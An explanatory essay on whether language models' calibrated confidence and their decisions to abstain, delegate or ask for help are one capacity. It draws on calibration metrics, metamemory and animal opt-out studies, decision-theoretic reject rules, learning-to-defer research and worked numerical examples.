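# Is knowing when to ask for help the same capacity as calibrated confidence?

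## What it would mean for confidence and deferral to be one capacity

A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have studied two remedies. One is confidence, an estimate the model attaches to each answer of how likely it is to be right. The other is deferral, a general term for declining a question, passing it on or asking for help. A model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would seem to have what both require, so a model with one ability might be expected to have the other. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what "the same capacity" means.

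*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. A model can pick one. It can abstain, for instance by replying "I don't know". It can delegate, as in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), where an expert's answer replaces the model's own and the model loses points for delegating. Or it can make a help request, such as asking for a list of past winners, and answer after reading it. The deferral policy is the rule that turns confidence, penalties and other inputs into one of these actions.

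Now suppose the question had left out the year. The model's confidence in any one name should fall, but an expert on engineering prizes could not help, because the missing information is which year the asker meant. Most abstention methods compare a confidence estimate with a threshold, and *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that such methods do not distinguish an ambiguous question from the model's own ignorance. A low score is a reason not to answer alone, but it does not show which kind of deferral would help, such as asking the user to clarify or consulting an expert.

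### Measuring confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Three imaginary models, which each answer ten questions and get six right, show how much calibration and discrimination can differ.

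| Model | Confidence in its answers | ECE | AUROC | What a threshold can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 | Answer above 75%: coverage 50%, accuracy 80% |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | Answer everything or nothing |
| C | 30% on the six right answers, 20% on the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 1 | Answer above 25%: coverage 60%, accuracy 100% |

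Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Model A's 90% group is right 80% of the time and its 60% group is right 40% of the time, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.20, and their average is 0.15. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers itself. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some inputs and abstain on the rest. Learning to defer is a related field that studies how to train a system to choose between its own prediction and a particular helper's.

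Model B illustrates the standard warning about ECE. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives a perfect score while treating right and wrong answers alike. Model C's figures are absurd as probabilities, but it could abstain perfectly with a threshold of 25%. Good abstention therefore needs discrimination and a well-placed threshold. Calibration matters when the threshold is set outside the model as a probability, because model C would answer nothing if it were told to answer only above 75%.

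Experimenters obtain confidence figures in two main ways. Stated confidence is what a model reports when asked. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Token-probability confidence comes from the probability a model computes at every step for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so experimenters can read off the probability of "2" directly. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low merely for being long.

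Stated confidence and token probabilities are each distorted in their own way. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three small open models to a training set of mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Stated confidence clustered at high values even when the answers were wrong. Token probabilities depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models fixed and changed only that text. Mean token confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence, which they held fixed, was 0.702. The choice of prompt therefore determined which measure looked better on average, so any finding that deferral follows one measure and not the other is uncertain for the same reason.

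Researchers often correct token probabilities by temperature scaling. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each option, and the correction divides all scores by a constant $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Scores of 8, 4, 2 and 0 give the top option a probability of 98% without scaling and 57% at a temperature of 4.1. Kumaran and colleagues found that temperature for OpenAI's GPT-4o by minimising ECE on 1,000 separate questions. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. Scaling never changes which option is favoured. Kumaran and colleagues also treat the AUROC as unaffected, but strictly this holds only with two options. With four, the rescaled probability of the top option also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the others.

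In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities over lettered answer options. They also had models estimate P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, and trained them to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. P(IK) is close to what a model can use to decide whether to defer, since it is available before any answer exists.

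These are all outputs. To study what produces them, researchers use activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

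Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Kumaran and colleagues built their direction by averaging activations over 25 high-confidence trials, subtracting the average over 25 low-confidence trials, and scaling the difference down. If adding this direction changes abstention, something along it affects the decision to abstain, though the direction may encode more than confidence.

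### Monitoring and control

The same problem arises in research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, distinguish an object level, where learning and remembering happen, from a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level to form a judgement of how well one knows something. Control carries information down to start, continue or stop an activity. Because control brings no information back to the meta-level, they argue that it needs a monitoring component that is "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control.

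One of the experiments they describe shows why the distinction is useful. People studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49% of the items. The test score can't show whether people misjudged what they had learned or judged it well enough and stopped studying anyway.

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) describes an experiment that measured confidence separately from the decision to withhold an answer. Seventy-one students answered all 60 items of a general-knowledge test, guessing where necessary, and rated the probability that each answer was right. They then took the test again, but could leave items blank. Each right answer earned one shekel, while a wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten. In the model behind the experiment, a person volunteers an answer when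 its assessed probability of being right exceeds a criterion. A person can therefore go wrong in three ways: their confidence may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, their decisions to volunteer answers may not follow their confidence, or their criterion may be too high or too low.

The students' confidence tracked correctness reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 when they had to recall the answer and 0.68 when they chose among five options. Its correlation with whether they volunteered an answer was even higher, at 0.97 and 0.93. They relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had nothing better to go on. The heavier penalty cut the number of volunteered answers from 30.9 to 26.9, which Koriat and Goldsmith interpret as a higher criterion for volunteering. A comparable measure for language models is the decision–truth gap,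 which is how much better, in AUROC, a confidence signal predicts whether the model later commits or abstains than whether its answer is right.

Animals cannot rate their confidence, so comparative psychologists built their tests around deferral. In the classic opt-out task, which *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes, an animal can attempt a problem for a large reward or decline it for a small certain one. Over hundreds of trials, monkeys learn to decline the hard problems.

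Declining hard trials proves little by itself, since an animal could learn to decline whenever the display looks a certain way. Experimenters therefore compare accuracy on trials with and without the option to decline. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, two monkeys judged which way a field of dots was drifting, and a sure bet appeared on a random half of the trials. The monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the bet than when it wasn't offered. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys were also more accurate on memory tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

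This comparison does not rule out other explanations. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) discusses one called response competition, in which an animal may press the opt-out button because no answer attracts it strongly. Researchers can address this by offering the choice to opt out before the test appears. The review also covers a precursor to asking for help, which is that apes look inside tubes for hidden food more often when they have not seen where it went.

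Language-model researchers adopted these designs almost unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues first made models answer every question, then gave them the option to abstain, as Koriat and Goldsmith had done with students. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, based the Delegate Game on the animal work. A model sees a teammate's record, then either answers each question or passes it to the teammate to maximise the team's total score. The game requires no self-report, and Ackerman adjusts for topic, question length and other surface cues that could stand in for confidence.

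The animal experiments use opting out as their measure of confidence, so they have little power to show that confidence and deferral are separate capacities. Testing whether deferral draws on the same capacity as confidence requires measuring confidence separately. Language models make this possible because they also provide stated confidence and token probabilities.

### Three readings of "the same capacity"

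On the weakest reading, confidence and deferral use the same information. Whatever lowers a model's confidence on the Rosenblatt question also makes it more likely to defer on it. Evidence for this reading would be that a model's confidence, measured when it cannot defer, predicts whether it defers when it can, beyond what topic, length and general difficulty predict. That last condition is demanding, because confidence and deferral could both simply respond to questions that are hard for everybody. Kadavath and colleagues raised this worry about P(IK), and found their models only somewhat better at predicting their own success than that of another model of similar ability. A correlation is also weaker evidence when developers have trained it in, as in *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), which derives the training targets for "I don't know" from the model's own confidence.

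If deferral didn't change when confidence did, or changed only with the wording of the offer, that would be evidence against shared information. Poor deferral decisions would not necessarily be, because confidence can influence them too. You et al. found that all seven of their main models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident. Yet all seven still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials when the penalty for consulting was so large that even a correct expert answer scored below a model's own wrong answer.

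A stronger reading is that confidence reports and deferral decisions depend on the same internal representation. Shared information is not enough to establish this, because two processes can compute separate estimates from the same facts. A probe trained on confidence that also predicts deferral would be modest evidence for a common representation, and steering that moves both together would be better evidence. An intervention that changes only one counts against a common representation, provided it acts before the deferral threshold is applied, since moving the threshold changes deferral on any theory. Subias and colleagues describe a clean separation in monkeys, though not one between confidence and deferral. Impairments of the prefrontal cortex disturb an animal's judgements about its memory or perception while the memory or perception itself is preserved.

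The most practically important reading is that calibrated confidence and deferral are one skill, so that improving one improves the other. Testing this requires training a model to give calibrated confidence and measuring its deferral on new tasks, then doing the reverse. If calibration means ECE alone, the claim fails, because temperature scaling can lower the ECE of a model's token probabilities without changing any decision the model has made. Training can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibrated statements, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had shifted among a few confidence values it used often without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

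You and colleagues trained models on the decision to consult. Regret, the points lost through poor choices, fell by 59% to 87%, while expected calibration error (ECE) changed by no more than 0.034 in either direction. This is evidence against confidence and deferral being one skill, but they could still share a representation, since the training may have improved only how the models use an existing signal. Improvement in both would also be ambiguous, because a model that has learned more facts may do better at both without a shared signal. A test of transfer therefore has to hold accuracy steady.

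## What decision theory says a deferral rule needs

Suppose a quiz awards one point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - \lambda(1-p)$ points if it answers. A blank scores zero, so answering pays when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) \ge 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

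A penalty of one point for a wrong answer puts the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, a penalty of four puts it at 80%, and a penalty of nine puts it at 90%. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, students who stood to lose one shekel should have volunteered any answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, while those who stood to lose ten should have volunteered only answers they thought at least 91% likely to be right. RiskEval, a test for language models, sets its threshold the same way.

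The rule goes back to *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject inputs instead of classifying them. It is usually written with the penalties assigned differently. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) attributes to this line of work a version in which rejecting an input has a constant penalty $c$, and the system should predict only if it is at least $1-c$ confident. If an error has a penalty of 1, setting $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$ gives the quiz threshold.

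Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. If the probabilities are exact, lowering the confidence threshold from 80% to 79% adds only answers with a 20% to 21% chance of being wrong. Adding up the expected errors from each such step gives the error rate without anyone grading the answers. Both this calculation and Chow's rule require exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds related to the classes. If a system overstates its confidence for one class and understates it for another, no single threshold suits both.

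The costs can also change while the model stays the same. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to human experts, who always answer correctly but work through a queue. The best policy defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below

$$1 - \frac{M}{c_e}$$

where $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $M$ is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue, including the delay to later questions. If $M$ were constant and $c_e$ were 1, this would be Chow's rule. But $M$ depends on the backlog and on the time left, so the same question at the same confidence can go to an expert when the queue is short and stay with the model when it is full. A model that starts to defer less has not necessarily become more confident.

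### Ranking and calibration do different jobs

If the penalty is four points, the threshold is 80%. The imaginary models A, B and C from earlier each answer ten questions and get six right. A fourth imaginary model, D, gives 99% confidence to its six right answers and 95% to its four wrong ones.

| Model | Confidence in its answers | ECE | AUROC | Score with a cut at 80% | Best score with any cut |
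|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 30% on the six right answers, 20% on the four wrong ones | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | +6, with a cut at 25% |
| D | 99% on the six right answers, 95% on the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 1 | −10 | +6, with a cut at 97% |

A deferral rule depends on how confidence ranks a model's answers to determine which cases to defer, and on calibration to determine where to put the cut. Model D is poorly calibrated, since the answers it gives with 95% confidence are all wrong, but a cut at 97% separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. With the textbook threshold of 80%, it answers everything, earning six points and losing sixteen. Model B's confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, but the model rightly abstains on all ten questions,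 because answering them all would lose ten points overall.

Someone with a set of marked answers could repair model D in two ways. They could try different thresholds until they found 97%, or they could recalibrate by replacing 99% with 100% and 95% with 0%, after which the 80% threshold works. The recalibrated figures work for any penalty, whereas a threshold found by trial may need another search when the penalty changes. Neither repair would raise model B's score.

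Sometimes the user needs an accurate probability, not only a good decision about whether to answer. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, give the example of a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction that this patient will not develop cancer is probably right, but a doctor who knows the risk is 30% may plan very different care. They therefore train a selector to withhold predictions whose probability is likely to be unreliable, however high or low it is. Such a system can keep a prediction at 50% and withhold one at 95%, so its deferrals need not follow the order of its confidence.

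### Why rescaling does not improve the order

Most recalibration methods rescale the model's confidence scores with a function $g$. If $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(s) \ge t$ exactly when $s \ge g^{-1}(t)$, so any set of answers that a threshold selects after rescaling could have been selected before it with a different threshold. Shen (2026) uses this fact in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* to prove that strictly increasing rescaling preserves every achievable combination of coverage and error rate. It also preserves the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

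Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show where this leaves a system that abstains. They start from an ideal system that makes the same predictions but accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal system has an accuracy of 100% until its coverage reaches $a$. Beyond that it has to take in wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to $a$ divided by the coverage. The selective classification gap at coverage $k$ is the distance between this ideal and the accuracy the real system achieves:

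$$\Delta(k) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{k}\right) - \text{acc}(k)$$

For a model that gets six out of ten questions right, the ideal accuracy is 100% at a coverage of 60% and 75% at a coverage of 80%. Model D reaches both. Model B can only choose at random which questions to answer, so its expected accuracy at a coverage of 60% is 60%, which is 40 percentage points below the ideal. Model A gets 80% right at a coverage of 50%, which is 20 points below the ideal of 100%.

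Rabanser and Papernot then bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(k) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term is uncertainty that no predictor could remove, such as the doubt about which year the asker meant in the prize question that left it out. The approximation term measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on the questions it accepts. The statistical term comes from testing on a finite sample, and the last term collects practical problems such as imperfect training and test data that differ from the training data. The remaining term, ranking error, is the loss from accepting the wrong questions:

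$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_k^{*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(x) \mid x \in A_k\right]$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the true chance that the model's answer to question $x$ is right, $A_k$ is the set of questions the system accepts, and $A_k^{*}$ is the best set of the same size. Suppose four answers have true chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the system may accept two. The best pair averages 0.85. If the system is most confident in the first and third and accepts those, the average is 0.75, so the ranking error is 0.10.

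No strictly increasing rescaling can reduce that 0.10, because it doesn't change which inputs are accepted at each coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classifiers of three sizes. Temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging changes how the inputs are ordered by confidence. The terms of the bound are not independent, since a larger network may improve both its answers and this ordering, and the bound does not separate the two effects.

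Some recalibration methods do change how questions rank by confidence. Temperature scaling can do so when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives the four options of one question probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16, and those of another 0.50, 0.49, 0.005 and 0.005. Applying a temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling each question's results to add up to one. The top probabilities become 0.38 and 0.46, so the second question now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot describe the resulting improvements in ranking as small.

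Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases to past results, can do harm by creating ties between confidence scores. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, which leaves far fewer places to set a deferral threshold.

Calibration and ranking differ mostly when calibration is averaged over all inputs, as ECE measures it. They are less separate under a stricter definition. Suppose model B's six right answers were all about history and its four wrong ones all about physics. Its 60% confidence is correct over all ten questions but wrong within each subject. Calibration within subjects would require 100% for history and 0% for physics, which would also rank the answers perfectly. Multicalibration requires this kind of calibration for many overlapping groups of inputs. Rabanser and Papernot relate it to the practical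 test of training a second predictor to spot the model's mistakes. Some ranking error remains if the second predictor does this better than the model's own confidence, but if no such predictor can, the confidence already ranks the answers close to the best available order.

### Calibration and deferral in real systems

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs and studied which pixels it should leave to a human reviewer. In one version, uncertainty was measured by running the network 30 times with random parts switched off and comparing the results. Temperature scaling slightly worsened this version's ECE, from 0.035 to 0.043. Its AUROC for detecting wrong pixels by their uncertainty stayed at 0.722, and deferral did not improve. Maganti points out that the scaling could not have changed how the pixels ranked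 by uncertainty, so this result illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

A comparison within the same experiment is more informative. Maganti also measured uncertainty by flipping and rotating each photograph and checking whether the predictions changed. Both versions had an ECE of 0.035, so ECE gives no reason to prefer either. But the version with flips and rotations had an AUROC of 0.881, and when each version deferred a quarter of the pixels in every image, the error rate among the remaining pixels fell by 79.5% with flips and rotations and by 42.4% with the random switching.

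In *Chinese Decision* (Yan and Guo, 2026), calibration and deferral move in opposite directions. Yan and Guo trained language models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to give probabilities for the options in a decision, and tested them on 307,900 decisions. E-AURC in the table below measures how much worse the model's ranking is than a perfect ranking of the same answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower values are better.

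| Parameters | Overall ECE | E-AURC | Accuracy on the 80% most confident decisions | ECE, general questions | Average ECE, medicine, law and finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.27% | 1.89% | 92.53% | 1.68% | 2.54% |
| 2 billion | 0.64% | 1.75% | 93.24% | 1.93% | 1.92% |
| 4 billion | 1.00% | 1.48% | 94.72% | 2.91% | 1.30% |

The largest model has the worst overall ECE but is the best at ranking its own errors. However, the overall ECE understates the smallest model's miscalibration. After temperature scaling, that model was overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors cancelled out when Yan and Guo pooled the decisions. In the three professional fields combined, both calibration and ranking improved with size. All three models are also very well calibrated by the usual standards. The example shows that ranking models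 by overall ECE can give the reverse of their ranking by deferral, but it is weak evidence that larger models lose calibration as they gain discrimination.

Shen's models are at the other extreme. Shen asked eleven small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, whatever its accuracy. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

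Temperature scaling could not repair the worst of these figures. Applied to a single stated confidence $s$, it computes

$$\hat{s} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Raising the temperature $T$ pushes a high confidence down towards 50% but never below it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, its ECE must therefore stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and the best temperature reached 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set ended up at this kind of floor.

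Platt scaling, which also shifts the log-odds by a constant, can produce confidences below 50%. It brought the same model's ECE down to 0.060. But Platt scaling is strictly increasing in this experiment, so the AUROC stayed at 0.477, slightly worse than chance. The recalibrated model is much like model B, in that its confidence is close to its accuracy but useless for choosing which questions to answer.

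Shen also tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions would work on another. For five models, Shen chose the threshold on the science questions, aiming to keep the error rate among answered questions within 20%. On TruthfulQA, all five exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Separate temperature scaling for each question set cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, mainly because the model then answered 34.8% of the questions instead of 99.4%. Scaling did not help Llama3.1-8B, which still answered 97.9% of the questions and got half of those wrong. Its AUROC on those questions was 0.519, so its confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and moving the threshold could do little to help.

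### Adding a helper

Abstaining always scores zero in the quiz, but the value of delegating depends on who takes over. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right and $q$ the helper's, and let delegating cost $c$ points. The model can expect $(1+\lambda)p - \lambda$ points from its own answer and $(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - c$ from the helper's, so delegating beats answering when

$$(1+\lambda)(q-p) > c$$

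If answering and delegating both have negative expected scores, abstaining is better than either. Since $q-p$ is at most 1, delegating can never beat answering when $c$ is greater than $1+\lambda$. You et al. created this situation with their largest penalty for consulting.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, called this kind of problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag work in the same framework and prove that, if delegating carries no penalty and all errors are equally bad, the best rule defers whenever the helper is at least as likely to be right as the model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a penalty for calling the helper and study cascades, in which a model that uses less compute goes first and one that uses more takes over some of the questions. The best rule hands over the questions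 on which the second model's advantage is greatest, whereas the common practice is to hand over those the first model is least confident about.

The two rules can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of correctly answering a question about a drug dose and a 40% chance of correctly answering one about tomorrow's exchange rate. The helper is a pharmacist, with a 99% chance on the first and 35% on the second. There is time to refer only one. Under a confidence cut, the model refers the exchange rate question, and the expected number of right answers is 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05. Under the best rule, it refers the drug dose question, and the expected number is 0.99 + 0.40 = 1.39. Referring neither would give 1.10, so the confidence cut is worse than having no helper.

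Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence alone is enough if ranking questions by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the helper. The simplest case is a helper who is equally reliable on everything, such as one who is always right. Confidence alone can fail when the helper is a specialist, like the pharmacist. It can also fail when some questions have unreliable answer keys, because the model and the helper both have a low chance of a right answer on these, so referring them is wasted. It can also fail when the kind of question changes, since the model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy.

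To delegate well, a model needs to estimate the helper's chance of being right on the question at hand, and its confidence in its own answer doesn't provide that estimate. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore delegate badly, which limits how far confidence and deferral could be one capacity. Ackerman's Delegate Game provides part of the missing information by showing the model its teammate's record. A model that knows only the teammate's average accuracy can do no better than compare its own confidence with that average.

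The helper's chance of being right is hard to estimate because its confidence is usually available only after it has answered. To address this, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small additional model on past questions that both the first model and the helper have answered. It predicts from the question alone how much better the helper would do.

Mozannar and Sontag build the estimate into the classifier. They add "defer" to its list of possible answers and train it with a loss that rewards probability on the right answer and, when the expert was right, on deferring. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the resulting outputs are

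$$\text{output for answer } i = \frac{\eta_i}{1+q}, \qquad \text{output for deferring} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

where $\eta_i$ is the true probability that answer $i$ is correct. On the drug question, the output for the best answer would be 0.70/1.99, or 35%, and the output for deferring would be 50%. The classifier defers, which is the best decision. Yet anyone who read the 35% as its confidence would conclude that it was badly calibrated, since such answers are right 70% of the time. The correct figure is still recoverable: dividing 35% by one minus the output for deferring gives back 70%. A system can thus defer optimally, contain an accurate estimate of its own chances and still show a misleading number.

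Training for deferral can also change which cases the classifier handles well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier facing two groups of cases, where the expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it learn the smaller group well, while the rule sends the larger group to the expert. The classifier's accuracy over all cases might then look poor, even though the system as a whole does as well as it can.

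*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) pairs a well-calibrated model with a less accurate helper. Li fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to read clinical trial reports and judge whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. In a preregistered analysis of 1,218 test cases, the model was right 92.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.017. The helper, Gemma 4 31B-it, was a general-purpose model almost eight times as large but not trained on this task, and it was right 87.5% of the time.

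The model's confidence worked well for abstention. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, compared with 7.3% of all answers. Delegation was another matter:

| Share of cases delegated | Accuracy, least confident cases delegated | Expected accuracy, random cases delegated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 30% | 89.7% | 91.1% |
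| 50% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Delegating the tenth of cases where the small model was least confident gained eight right answers overall, but Li computed no interval for the difference and so claims no improvement. When 30% or 50% of cases were delegated, choosing them by confidence did worse than choosing them at random. The cases that were hard for the small model were even harder for the large model it delegated to. On the 243 cases where the small model was least confident, it got about 74% right and the large model got about 69%.

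The helper could correct only the 37 of 1,218 cases where it was right and the small model was wrong. On another 100, the small model was right and the helper was wrong. Even a rule with perfect knowledge of both models' answers could have raised accuracy only to 95.7%. Li also trained a rule on separate data to choose which cases to delegate, and detected no difference between it and the confidence threshold. With so few correctable cases, such a rule has little to learn from. The released model delegates nothing, which Li had decided after an earlier version lost accuracy by delegating.

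If the low-confidence cases had gone to a careful human reviewer instead, the model's confidence scores would have supported good delegation without any change in calibration, because such a reviewer is roughly equally reliable on all of those cases.

### When a question is worth asking

A model that asks for information still does the task itself, so the value of asking depends on what the reply would change. Suppose an assistant has to book a flight to Portland, and there is a 70% chance that the user means Portland, Oregon, and a 30% chance that they mean Portland, Maine. In another task, it has to name the winner of tonight's match, and the favourite has a 70% chance of winning. The assistant is correctly 70% confident in both cases.

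If success earns one point and failure loses one, acting at once has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in either task. Asking deducts $c$ points. The user can settle the first doubt with one word, after which success is certain, so asking scores $1-c$ and is better than acting at once if $c$ is below 0.6. Nobody can settle the second doubt before the match, so asking leaves the chance of success at 70% and the expected score at $0.4-c$, which is worse than acting at once for any positive $c$.

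There are cases in between. Suppose the assistant has to post a parcel to an address that is 70% likely to be current, and the user knows whether the recipient has moved but not where to. Asking cannot raise the chance that this address is right. It does allow the assistant to hold back the parcel in the 30% of cases where posting it would fail. The expected score is $0.7-c$, so asking pays if it costs less than 0.3. All three situations follow from one formula. If $p'$ is the chance of success after the reply, then the value of asking before its cost is

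$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\ (1+\lambda)p' - \lambda\right)\right] - \max\left(0,\ (1+\lambda)p - \lambda\right)$$

The confidence $p$ appears in the second term, but the first depends on the possible replies and on what the assistant could do with them.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, develop a general rule for such decisions. They treat uncertainty as a joint property of an agent and its source of support, which may be a user, a database or a piece of software. They define the value of support as the probability, given the task and the agent's draft answer, that support would materially improve the result. On tasks with a checkable answer, an improvement usually means that the draft is wrong and the supported answer is right. They look for the policy under which the agent asks least often while missing no more than a chosen share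 of the cases where support would have helped.

The best policy asks for help whenever the value of support exceeds some threshold. Since every request counts the same, an agent can catch the most cases where help matters with the fewest requests by starting with the tasks where help is most likely to matter. On four kinds of task, from medical diagnosis to household planning, agents asked far less often under a version of this policy than when they decided for themselves, and they missed about as many cases where help would have mattered, or fewer.

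Kiyani and colleagues' measure ignores the possibility that support turns a right answer into a wrong one. This is harmless if the support is a reliable database, but it would matter a great deal in Li's cascade, where the helper would have improved 3% of the answers and spoiled 8%. The measure would give support a positive value there, even though delegating everything would lower accuracy. For a fallible helper, the difference between the chance of being right with support and the chance without it is the better guide.

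Both Kiyani and colleagues and Saketos and colleagues also have to deal with missing feedback, because an agent that acts alone does not find out whether help would have improved the result. If it wrongly concludes that it can manage some type of task, it stops asking and never receives the evidence that would correct it. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have the agent ask at random on a small share of the tasks below the threshold for asking. Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so that it keeps deferring until enough expert answers have come in. Under either method, a sensible policy will sometimes have the model ask for help on questions it would probably have got right.

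### What choices alone can reveal

These rules specify which choices are best, but models can arrive at the same choices in different ways. One model might have accurate confidence and abstain below 80%, while another has inflated confidence, like model D's, and abstains below 97%. If they rank their answers alike and the two thresholds fall at the same place in that ranking, they abstain on exactly the same questions. Varying the penalty would show the order in which each model gives up questions, but not whether an unusual abstention rate comes from distorted confidence or a badly placed threshold.

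A model might also make these choices without estimating a probability. It could have learned in training to decline questions about recent events and obscure people, and score well because it tends to get those questions wrong. By the standards of decision theory, it would do as well as a model that computed its chance of being right and compared it with a threshold. Telling the two apart requires a separate measure of confidence.

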